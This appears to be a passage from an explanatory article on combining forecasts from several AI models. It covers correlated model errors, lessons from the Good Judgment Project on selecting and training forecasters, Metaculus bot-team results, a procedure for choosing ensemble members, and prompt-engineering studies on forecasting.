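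For forecasts, a builder can do something similar by subtracting a good reference forecast, such as a market price, from each model's probability and correlating the remainders. This calculation doesn't use the outcome. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic also left out the outcome when they measured how far apart two models' probabilities were on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting were further away. The weakness of such measures is that they don't distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct insights.

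No one seems to have published a comparison of error correlations between people and current models on the same forecasting questions, but the data for one are accumulating. Metaculus's Pros and bots have had questions in common for six seasons. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts from political experts, the Metaculus community and three commercial AI systems side by side. However, the experts answered only six of the questions, and the forecast dates differ by up to eight weeks, so some forecasters had seen news that others had not.

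#### The gain over the members

The most direct test is to score the pooled forecast, the average model and the best model on past questions and compare the three, which doesn't require calculating correlations. In Kohli's main dataset, a majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. In the other two datasets, the vote did worse than the best model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

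A pool with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model configurations to check product labels, and the panel counted as only 2.6 independent voters but beat every member. A pool's usefulness depends on how much better the best member is than the others, and whether the builder can identify that member in advance. Kohli could identify the best model only because the right answers were known.

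### Many answers from one model

The simplest way to build a pool is to ask one model the same question many times, but a study of Fermi estimates shows that this can add little. Fermi questions ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank. The answers are numbers, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Each question also has a fixed true value that, unlike a future event, doesn't depend on chance.

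For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open models to 529 such questions. They measured errors in orders of magnitude and split each one into three parts: the model's overall bias, its typical error on that question, and how far the single answer deviated from that typical error. Averaging a model's repeated answers can remove only the last part. For the median model, the typical error on each question accounted for 91% of the variance.

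The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models. By the formula, thirty answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth 1.65. In practice, a team of thirty copies reduced the error by 1.7% for the median model. If the copies had been unbiased on every question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

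The copies did not influence one another. Their errors were almost uncorrelated once the model's typical error on each question was subtracted. They repeated the same mistake with small variations, and averaging removed only the variations.

Mixing models helped more. Pooling five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than the average error of five teams that each used only one of the models. But the mixture was no better than a team of copies of its best member. None of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried significantly beat the single most accurate model. Among mixtures of five, the pool's error followed the members' average error almost exactly (a correlation of 0.98) and had hardly any relation to how correlated the members' errors were.

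A correlation across questions also depends on which questions the test contains. The true answers in this test ranged over more than a hundred orders of magnitude, and a few questions with enormous errors can raise the correlation between any two models. When Fortuna and Bertalanič reduced the influence of such questions, the correlation between two models' average errors fell from 0.83 to about 0.65. The models also had no web search and little room to reason. A forecasting bot that searches the web may find different articles on each run, so its forecasts may vary more than these answers did.

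### More accurate models, more similar errors

Two papers from 2025 found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice exam question when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

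Comparing the models with random choice somewhat overstates how alike they are, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers that independent students would also tend to choose. Tempting answers are a weaker explanation for why some pairs of models agreed more than others. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an underlying architecture and, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those factors, between models that were individually more accurate. On the first leaderboard, a typical increase in one model's accuracy raised agreement by 5.5 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 2.2. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

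This measure can't be used on yes-or-no questions, where two forecasters who are both wrong must have given the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised one that can be, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given the two models' accuracy, from their observed agreement, then divides the result by its largest possible value. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, they score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. For multiple-choice questions, the measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so a small difference in confidence doesn't count as full disagreement.

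Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Kohli saw the same pattern on a small scale, where a panel of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth 1.9 independent voters, fewer than the full panel of nine models was worth.

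None of this means that pools of better models are worse. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two effects. If two models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then both err with probability

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

A pair of models can become much better even as their errors become more correlated and each model adds less to the other. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on 15% of questions. If they improve until each is wrong on 10% while the correlation rises to 0.5, they are both wrong on 5.5%.

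The formula also shows why a modest drop in correlation can do little to reduce the errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models on true and false claims, using classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

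When models are equally accurate, a lower correlation between their errors helps. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared three answers from one strong model with one answer each from three different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models, and the mixed group's accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher on average. When the models differed in accuracy, however, a simple majority vote of three usually did worse than the best of the three. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that a weaker forecaster can still improve a group more than a stronger one that duplicates existing members. In Aitchison and colleagues' best pool, for example, Grok 4 was the hardest member to replace, although it ranked third of five on its own.

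### Questions that every model gets wrong

The average correlation between pairs of models can fail to reveal questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three miss the first question, and a different model misses each of the others. In another case, nobody misses the first question, and a different pair of models misses each of the others. In both cases, every model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models are wrong together on exactly one, as we would expect if their errors were independent. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero in both cases, even though only the first includes a question that all three models miss.

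Chen proves that the share of problems every model fails cannot be calculated from pairwise correlations, and then measures it directly. The study covered 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above the prediction.

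The gap grew with the size of the pool. The prediction was right for two models, but for 67 the actual rate of joint failure was about two and a half times the predicted rate. Chen attributes this to a few problems that every model fails for some common reason, while errors on the rest are closer to independent. Adding models would then make joint failure rarer on most problems but not on those few.

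Chen also warns against correlating marks of right and wrong, because they don't show how close a model was to the other answer and their correlation depends on how often the models are wrong. On the same mathematics problems, the marks had a correlation of 0.53, while the models' underlying tendencies to err had an estimated correlation of 0.78. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the 0.53 figure and concluded that joint failures were 32 times as common as predicted. Correlations from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless both the question format and the calculation match.

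Question format also made a large difference. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options, there were 10 questions that no model got right. With a short list of options, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right one, if only by luck.

Chen's limit applies to systems that output one of their members' answers, but a similar limit holds for an average of probabilities, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. If every model puts an event below 20% and it happens, the pool's Brier score is at least 0.64, and extremizing makes it worse. A builder should count the questions in past data that every model got badly wrong, alongside any average correlation.

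Human groups fail in this way as well, as the Good Judgment Project's volunteers did on the China Sea question.

### Why models err together

No study has yet separated the possible causes. The most obvious is that developers train their models on much of the same public internet text, so the models absorb the same facts, gaps and popular opinions. Spiro found a hint of this in human and model errors across five subject areas. Before the release of ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters had overestimated technology questions by 25 percentage points on average, and so did the models. Across the five areas, the human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87. But that is only five data points, and the human and model errors are again measured against the same outcomes, so the resemblance may be partly an artefact.

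Shared text may also explain the Fermi results, in which all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. But this tendency accounted for only about 17% of the variation in a model's typical errors, and the models still erred together after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed its effect. The researchers note that peculiar questions or mistakes in the answer key could also produce common errors, although an audit suggested that the answer key contributed little.

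Another possible cause is later training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained this way. Wang and colleagues suggest that no developer trains its general models to predict football matches, so the models' forecasts are by-products of similar methods and turn out alike.

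If each developer's methods were distinctive, models from different developers would make clearly different mistakes. The measured difference is usually modest.

| Study | Mean error correlation, same developer or family | Different developers or families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, easier mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, main dataset | 0.44 | 0.39 |
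| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In Kohli's main dataset, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between model families. Using models from several companies is a reasonable start, but a builder still has to measure whether it made the forecasts more independent.

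Forecasting bots can also make the same errors because they read the same news. Bots that research the same question at the same time are likely to find the same few articles, and all six models in the World Cup test started from an identical file. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends that tests of such groups report how much evidence the members shared as well as which models they used. Shared news can't fully explain why models err together, since Spiro's models and the Fermi models did so without searching for anything.

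The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were less varied than the general public, and many must have read the same newspapers. But each had their own career and memories of earlier crises, and each decided what to look up and when to stop. One volunteer might know a country's politics from living there, while another knew only how often its governments had fallen. A group of models starts without most of these differences, so its builder has to supply them by choosing dissimilar models or giving the models different material.

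## Choosing members by track record

The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters solely by their rank at the end of a season. Seasons lasted about nine months and usually had more than 100 questions. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend the same method to organisers with enough resources, starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. They also cite evidence that the skill of a crowd's members may matter more than the formula that combines their answers.

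The builder of an AI system can choose from a few dozen models, and a model's developer may replace it before it has answered 100 forecasting questions.

### How long the good scores lasted

A high score in one season reflects both skill and luck, and only the skill carries over to the next. Across all of GJP's forecasters, scores in successive years had a correlation of 0.65, according to AI Impacts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the first year. In the second year they should average 0.65 × 2.4, or about 1.6, and only about a quarter of them should reach the top 2% again.

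GJP's superforecasters did much better than that, with about 70% keeping their status from one year to the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they did not fall towards the average as expected, two years in a row, although AI Impacts describes "some regression to the mean". The 70% is comparable with the calculated quarter only if keeping superforecaster status required scoring in the top 2% again.

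Estimates of how well a record predicts later accuracy vary a good deal. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite an analysis of 515 GJP forecasters that randomly split each person's questions into two halves of about 21. Scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.75. Leaderboard ranks from one season to the next had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44, and in GJP's prediction markets the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. Random halves come from the same months, when a person has the same free time and colleagues, so the 0.75 probably overstates how well a record predicts accuracy the following year.

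### Traits and habits of accurate forecasters

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied what distinguished accurate forecasters among 743 GJP participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. The table gives the study's correlations with accuracy, as listed by Atanasov and Himmelstein, but with the signs reversed so that a positive number means more accurate forecasts.

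| Trait or habit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often the person updated a forecast | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Completing visual patterns, a test of reasoning | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Resisting answers that are intuitive but wrong | 0.15 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Skill with numbers | 0.09 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

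Habits predicted accuracy better than traits did. But part of the advantage of frequent updating came from GJP's daily scoring. People who kept revising gained as the answer became clearer, even if their first forecasts were ordinary. The best statistical model combined traits, working conditions and habits. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 41% of the differences in accuracy between people.

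Reputation was a poor guide to a forecaster's accuracy. Among the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, one found no relation between accuracy and how often other researchers cited a forecaster's publications, and another found a weak relation. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts in greater demand were more overconfident.

### Skill, company and effort

Talent can't fully explain the superforecasters' lasting accuracy, because they also worked in elite teams. Members of these teams were more likely than other forecasters to share news and ask each other questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. The 2015 paper on cultivating superforecasters gives four explanations for their success: ability and thinking style, task-specific skills, motivation, and a richer environment. It concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and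 partly created".

The superforecasters earned their first-year scores before joining an elite team, which shows that they already had some of their skill. So many kept their status in later years, which suggests that something afterwards also helped them. The Good Judgment Project could have measured how much it helped by leaving a random half of the top scorers in ordinary teams, but it promoted them all.

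A builder who selects a model by its track record gets only the ability it already had. A title doesn't motivate a model, and other models help it only if the builder connects them. Many models do have a counterpart to effort, a setting that makes them reason for longer. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, with the two bots in each pair differing only in this setting. The bot that reasoned for longer did better in all eight pairs (p = 0.004). With GPT-5.1, the longer setting raised the average peer score from 4.6 to 11.3. All the pairs answered the same questions, so the eight results aren't fully independent. Still, a test that compares models at different settings may be measuring effort as much as ability.

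### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues (2021) divide accuracy into three parts in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Their model assumes that a hidden quantity Z decides each event, which happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading X of that quantity and turns it into a probability. On a scale where Z has a variance of 1, the parts are:

- Bias: the average of X minus the average of Z. A forecaster with a positive bias expects too many events to happen.
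- Information: the covariance of X and Z, which measures how far the forecasts rise and fall with what will actually happen.
- Noise: the variance of X minus that covariance. This is variation in the forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcomes.

Two people can vary their forecasts equally, between 20% and 80%, while one responds to real evidence (information) and the other to irrelevant headlines (noise).

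When Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to GJP's data, superforecasters differed from other forecasters mainly in having less noise, and to a lesser extent in having smaller bias and better information. Averaging cancels noise that differs from person to person, so it helps superforecasters less. This helps explain why GJP's combining formula greatly improved the forecasts of ordinary volunteers but added little to those of superforecasters, a result AI Impacts reports from a seminar by GJP's leaders.

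A builder can easily remove some of a model's noise by asking it the same question several times and averaging the answers. If the system will do this anyway, there is little reason to prefer a model whose answers vary less between runs. But a model that misreads a question the same way on every run is also noisy in Satopää's sense, and averaging its answers doesn't correct the misreading. Builders should therefore compare candidates on their averaged forecasts, since those are what the system would use.

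### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The newspaper columnist David Ignatius published a leaked version in 2013, and later accounts cited an unpublished 2015 paper by Goldstein and colleagues as evidence for it. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, argues that the 2015 paper doesn't support the claim.

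Goldstein and colleagues combined GJP's forecasts in several ways and compared the results with a prediction market for analysts inside the US intelligence community. On GJP's doubled Brier scale, the analysts' market scored 0.23 and GJP's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower. That method weighted forecasters by their past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then extremized the result. The researchers picked it after seeing the scores, although several other GJP methods scored within 2% of it.

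GJP and the analysts had combined their forecasts differently. GJP also ran a prediction market, which did only about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of GJP's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. technicalities and colleagues conclude that at least part of the 35% came from the formula. The formula's share is unknown because nobody applied it to individual analysts' forecasts.

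The comparison also had no pool made up only of superforecasters, as the company Good Judgment later confirmed. A commenter on the review had pointed out that GJP's best method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers along with a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* adds that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

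The forecasters and analysts also differed in other ways. GJP paid its volunteers, and commenters suggested that analysts may trust secret information too much. Analysts may also have traded on questions outside their specialities. The review found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. That unpublished study used public health questions, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

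A builder can make the same mistake when comparing systems. If one system takes a median and another uses fitted weights and extremizes, the builder can't tell from their scores which has the better models. To compare the models, the builder has to combine each system's forecasts with the same formula.

### Select crowds

In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) studied a compromise between trusting the best forecaster and averaging everyone. They ranked people by an indicator of ability, such as the accuracy of a few recent judgments, and averaged the judgments of only the top few, typically five. Across 90 existing datasets and in simulations, this method was accurate in a wide range of settings, while the best individual and the whole crowd each did well in some settings and badly in others.

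An example shows when each strategy works best. Suppose there are twenty forecasters. Unavoidable error adds 0.10 to each person's Brier score, and independent noise adds another 0.03. Some forecasters also overestimate every probability by 25 percentage points. The table gives the expected Brier scores.

| Who overestimates | Best forecaster | Average of top five | Average of all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
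| Nobody | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| The fifteen outside the top five | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.137 |
| Everyone but the best forecaster | 0.130 | 0.146 | 0.158 |

When nobody is biased, extra members remove a little more noise. In the second case, averaging all twenty removes almost all the noise, but the combined forecast keeps three quarters of the weaker members' bias. Using the best forecaster alone is the most accurate choice only when all the others share a large error.

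The example also assumes that the ranking is correct. In practice, the person ranked first may have been lucky, and someone ranked fourth may be better. A select crowd only needs to contain mostly good forecasters, and choosing such a group is much easier than identifying the best forecaster.

### How large a team of bots should be

FutureEval directly tests select crowds of bots. Metaculus built bot teams of other sizes from the same ranking it had used to pick the team of ten, and compared each with the Pro team.

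In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, and the team of four had the highest score, though differences within this range were too small to trust. Larger teams did worse, with scores levelling off at about 50 members. Wilson reports that in the summer the top ten bots together scored −0.26 and all 274 together scored −12.08. Teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten.

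In spring, the top bot typically gave the true outcome about 96% as much probability as the Pros did, and a small team gave it about 98% as much. In summer, the figure for the whole field was 89%. Adding a second member produced most of the gain from pooling.

These results don't show that ten is the right size for every system. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so the larger teams also had weaker members. In spring, 65 of the 173 bots were Metaculus's own simple bots, and eleven of those used the same model, DeepSeek-R1. A median protects a team from a few bad members but not from a large group with similar faults. A team of 50 strong and dissimilar bots might still do better than a team of ten, but no season has had 50 such bots. Metaculus suggests testing teams of bots with complementary strengths, because a bot that excels at one kind of question may rank too low overall to be chosen.

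### Separating skill from luck

Metaculus chose the bots on one set of questions and tested them on another, and the spring scores show how much this matters. The top ten's average peer scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, each with a 95% confidence interval about 8.5 points wide, or a standard error of about 2.2. If 173 bots had equal skill and independent luck, the highest score would still be about six points above their true level, which is as large as the whole range within the top ten.

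Testing a team on the questions used to choose it would therefore overstate its skill, and the problem grows with the number of possible teams. Thirty-eight models can form 501,942 teams of five. With that many to choose from, the best team's score on past questions will be due a good deal to luck, even if all the models are equally skilled.

The bots' records carried over within the season. Six of the ten bots that Metaculus chose were also among the ten best bots on the questions shared with the Pros. By chance alone, we would expect fewer than one.

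One season of questions can separate strong bots from weak ones, but it's too few to rank the strong ones. With 99 shared questions in the spring, Metaculus could measure the difference between the bot and Pro teams only to within about 3.6 points. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to two points would have taken about 320 questions, more than the 297 that Metaculus scored in the whole tournament.

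Missing forecasts also complicate the ranking, because a high average on a few questions may be luck. One bot, futuresearch, answered 51 questions and had an average high enough for the top five, but its total put it 41st. A builder choosing members for a system that must answer every question has the same reason to penalise missing forecasts. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of the spring entrants, handles the problem by relating features to scores only for the 42 bots with at least 100 scored questions.

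### Is the record the bot's or the model's?

A track record can be a less reliable guide to a bot than to a human forecaster, who changes little from year to year. A bot's record reflects a particular combination of model, settings, instructions and searches, and its developer can change any of them at any time. FutureEval lets outside developers update their bots during a season, so some of the spring's totals mix results from more than one model.

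In the spring survey, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had a correlation of 0.42 with a bot's score, the highest of the 33 features Metaculus tested. This would account for about 18% of the differences in bots' scores. The correlation was 0.26 for using any GPT-5 model and about zero for using one of Anthropic's Opus models. None of these correlations was significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of features. Developers who adopt the newest model quickly may also be more careful in other ways.

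The program around the model matters too. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covered autumn 2025, concludes that once everyone uses leading models, choices about that program make a much larger difference. This fits the spring results, in which 17 bots finished ahead of Metaculus's best simple bot.

A model's release date is a weak substitute for a track record. Among Metaculus's bots with a common set of instructions, the older o3 averaged 8.5 points and ranked fourth, ahead of the standard version of GPT-5.2, which averaged 6.5. With both on the longer reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5.2 by 2.7 points. The uncertainty intervals for these scores all overlap, so the order could easily change with another set of questions. But the results give no reason to replace a tested model just because a newer one exists.

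Waiting for a long record means choosing among older models. The spring tournament's questions opened between January and mid-April, the last ones resolved in May, and Wilson published the analysis in September. A builder who waited for it would have been choosing among models more than four months old. A practical alternative is to run a new model alongside the old one on the same live questions. The same unexpected events then affect both scores, so the difference between them is less noisy than a comparison across seasons.

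### Accuracy against dissimilarity

GJP ranked people by accuracy alone, which is the best rule when members err independently. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves this for yes-or-no answers, showing that the best team of k models is the k most accurate if every model is right more than half the time. When errors are correlated, a slightly less accurate model may add more to the team than a more accurate one.

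For a pool that averages probabilities, a builder can check this directly. Suppose a pool of k members has a Brier score of P on past questions, and a candidate has a score of S. Multiply the pool's error by the candidate's error on each question, and let C be the average of these products. The enlarged pool's score is

(k²P + 2kC + S) / (k + 1)²

which is lower than P whenever S + 2kC is less than (2k + 1)P. Take a pool of four that scores 0.120 and a candidate that scores 0.160. If C is 0.10, adding the candidate improves the pool to 0.115. If C is 0.12, because the candidate tends to miss the same questions, the pool gets worse and scores 0.122. A candidate as accurate as the pool can never make it worse, however similar the two are. A weaker candidate has to earn its place by making different mistakes.

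Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a related measure for people, the contribution score, which is how much a crowd's accuracy changes when a given person is included. Both measures depend on the other members, so a model that improves one pool may add nothing to another.

#### Choosing by shared information

Turkmen and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their method starts with the model whose answers reveal most about the truth. It then repeatedly adds the model that reveals most beyond what the chosen ones already do, until the team reaches the number of models the builder can afford to query. If the models are equally likely to err on true and false statements, the gain from a candidate is

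what its answers reveal about the truth − how predictable its answers are from the team's + how predictable its errors are from the team's

The last term is positive because knowing that two models tend to fail together in a recognisable pattern helps a builder work out the right answer. The method's rule for combining answers can use such patterns, but a plain average can't, so a builder who takes a plain average loses the benefit in the last term.

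On two question-answering tests and a set of film reviews, this method consistently beat choosing the most accurate models, using the same number of queries. In one medical example, almost all the models in a GPT-only team with an average accuracy of 81% made the same mistake. Four models from different developers, with an average accuracy of 72%, outvoted that mistake. The example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

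The same paper shows that shared errors limit what even a perfect choice of models can achieve. If every model is right 80% of the time, the lowest possible error rate for an unlimited number of them is 3% when the correlation between their underlying tendencies to err is 0.2, 12% when it is 0.5 and 17% when it is 0.8.

#### Choosing without knowing the answers

Both calculations so far need past questions with known outcomes, which a new model doesn't have. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure that needs only samples of text. They collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when a program compressed them together instead of separately. Texts with a similar structure compress well together. They then repeated the measurement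 with the characters of each answer shuffled and removed the part of the original result that this reproduced, since that part reflects only length and the mix of characters.

Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and found that pairs of models further apart on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). When they held this measure fixed, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes. A builder who picks two models because their written reasons sound different may therefore gain nothing.

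Under majority vote, teams of five chosen by the measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other teams of equal ability, and slightly more correct ones. The vote gave no answer when fewer than three members agreed, so some of the avoided errors were blanks rather than correct answers. A forecasting system can't leave a question blank, although disagreement among its members would at least pull their average towards the middle.

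The comparison was with teams of similar accuracy, not with the best single model, which did as well as any mixture in several earlier tests. Neither paper tested forecasts of future events or models that search the web. A correlation of −0.22 is too weak for judging a particular pair. The measure is most useful for deciding which of several equally accurate models to try first.

### A selection procedure

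The following procedure keeps GJP's reliance on scores and adds a check for similarity. Its numbers are rough guides.

1. Define each candidate completely: the model version, its reasoning setting, instructions, searches and number of runs. Treat any change as a new candidate.
2. Have all candidates answer the same live questions at the same time, on the subjects the system will face. Aim for at least 100 questions, and 300 if possible.
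3. Set aside the most recent third of the questions for the final test. Keep related questions together, such as races in the same election, so that one surprise doesn't affect both parts.
4. On the remaining questions, drop the candidates that are clearly worse than the leaders. Don't treat small differences among the rest as a ranking.
5. Start with the most accurate candidate and add whichever one improves the pooled score most. Stop when the improvement becomes negligible, which will usually happen before the tenth member. Where two candidates are about equally good, take the one from a different developer or with less similar text.
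6. On the questions set aside, compare the chosen team with its best member alone, with an equally large team chosen only by accuracy, and with all the candidates together. Use the same combining formula for every team. If the chosen team has no advantage over the best member, use the best member, which is cheaper.
7. When a new model appears, run it beside the current members without counting its forecasts. Replace one member at a time, and only after the new model has improved the pool on questions that it answered before anyone knew the outcomes.

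## Giving the models different information and instructions

After choosing the models for a group, a builder still has to give each one instructions and information. The Good Judgment Project (GJP) instructed its volunteers with a short course, while a builder instructs a model with a prompt, the text that a program sends to the model along with the question. A good prompt or news source may make every member more accurate. Giving members different prompts or sources may also make their errors less alike, which is especially important when the models are similar.

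### What GJP's course achieved

The course centred on base rates, the frequencies of similar past events. If a country had tested a long-range missile in 6 of the last 20 four-month periods, a trained forecaster would start near a 30% chance of a test in the next four months, then adjust for current news. Volunteers also learned to average independent estimates, use statistical models with care, revise a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and avoid common mistakes such as overconfidence. In the third year GJP added advice on political analysis, such as studying the main players and the institutions that constrain them.

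*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training, which GJP assigned at random, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. The benefit lasted for months. Mellers and colleagues found that people working alone in the second year averaged 0.21 with training and 0.23 without it in the first week of a question, and 0.12 and 0.13 in the last week (scores halved to the ordinary scale). Training helped teams less. That year, trained and untrained teams both scored 0.08 in the last week, perhaps because team members picked up good habits from one another.

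It is less clear which part of the course worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the principles they had used in each explanation. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar past events were more accurate, and the political advice had no visible benefit. But forecasters chose which principles to use, so these are only correlations. For example, people who wrote post-mortems had worse scores, probably because they wrote them after bad forecasts.

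Accurate forecasters in the 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues also updated their forecasts often. People who update often usually make small changes, because little has happened since their last forecast. Training still helped after Mellers and colleagues controlled for how often and how late people forecast, so it did more than prompt them to return to the website.

Bots can't show this habit in FutureEval because each question is open to them for only 90 minutes. A system that follows a question for months could forecast daily, but a model's answers vary from run to run even when the news has not changed, and the builder has to keep this variation from looking like an update. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, and giving the model its earlier forecast and only the new articles might also help. One developer had a bot read and correct its past output and believes this explains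 the bot's late rise in the spring 2026 rankings, according to Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*.

### From a course to a prompt

All of GJP's advice fits easily in a prompt, but it was probably already in the model's training data. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), including Tetlock and Mellers, tested whether repeating it helps. They compared 37 prompts with a bare request for a probability, using GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Claude 3.5. The 100 yes-or-no questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, and the models received no news. The table shows some of the results. A negative number means a better Brier score than with the bare request.

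| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of how often the event would occur in similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

The two prompts about past frequencies lowered the models' average Brier score by about 5% or 6%, close to the low end of the improvement GJP's course produced in people. Chance could explain these improvements. After correction for the number of prompts, the p-value for the best one is 0.13. (The paper lists 0.77, apparently because it applied the correction twice.) A simpler analysis in the paper found both improvements significant, but it did not account for the tendency of forecasts on the same question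 to be similar.

Longer prompts did no better in a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Schoenegger and colleagues combined all the promising instructions from research on human judgment, but the estimated gain was 0.009, again small enough to be due to chance. Another prompt, written by superforecasters, asked the model to think of related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and then revise its first answer. It made forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023.

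The models' Brier scores averaged about 0.216 in the first study, not far below the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50%. Advice on weighing evidence can't help much when a forecaster has almost none, so prompts might matter more for a bot that reads the news.

### Why Bayesian prompts may fail

Both prompts that did significantly worse in the first study sound sensible. Bayesian reasoning, for example, is the standard method for revising a probability. It multiplies the odds of an event by the probability of seeing the new evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. One report that is twice as likely if the event is coming raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Three independent reports of that strength raise them to 8 to 4, or 67%.

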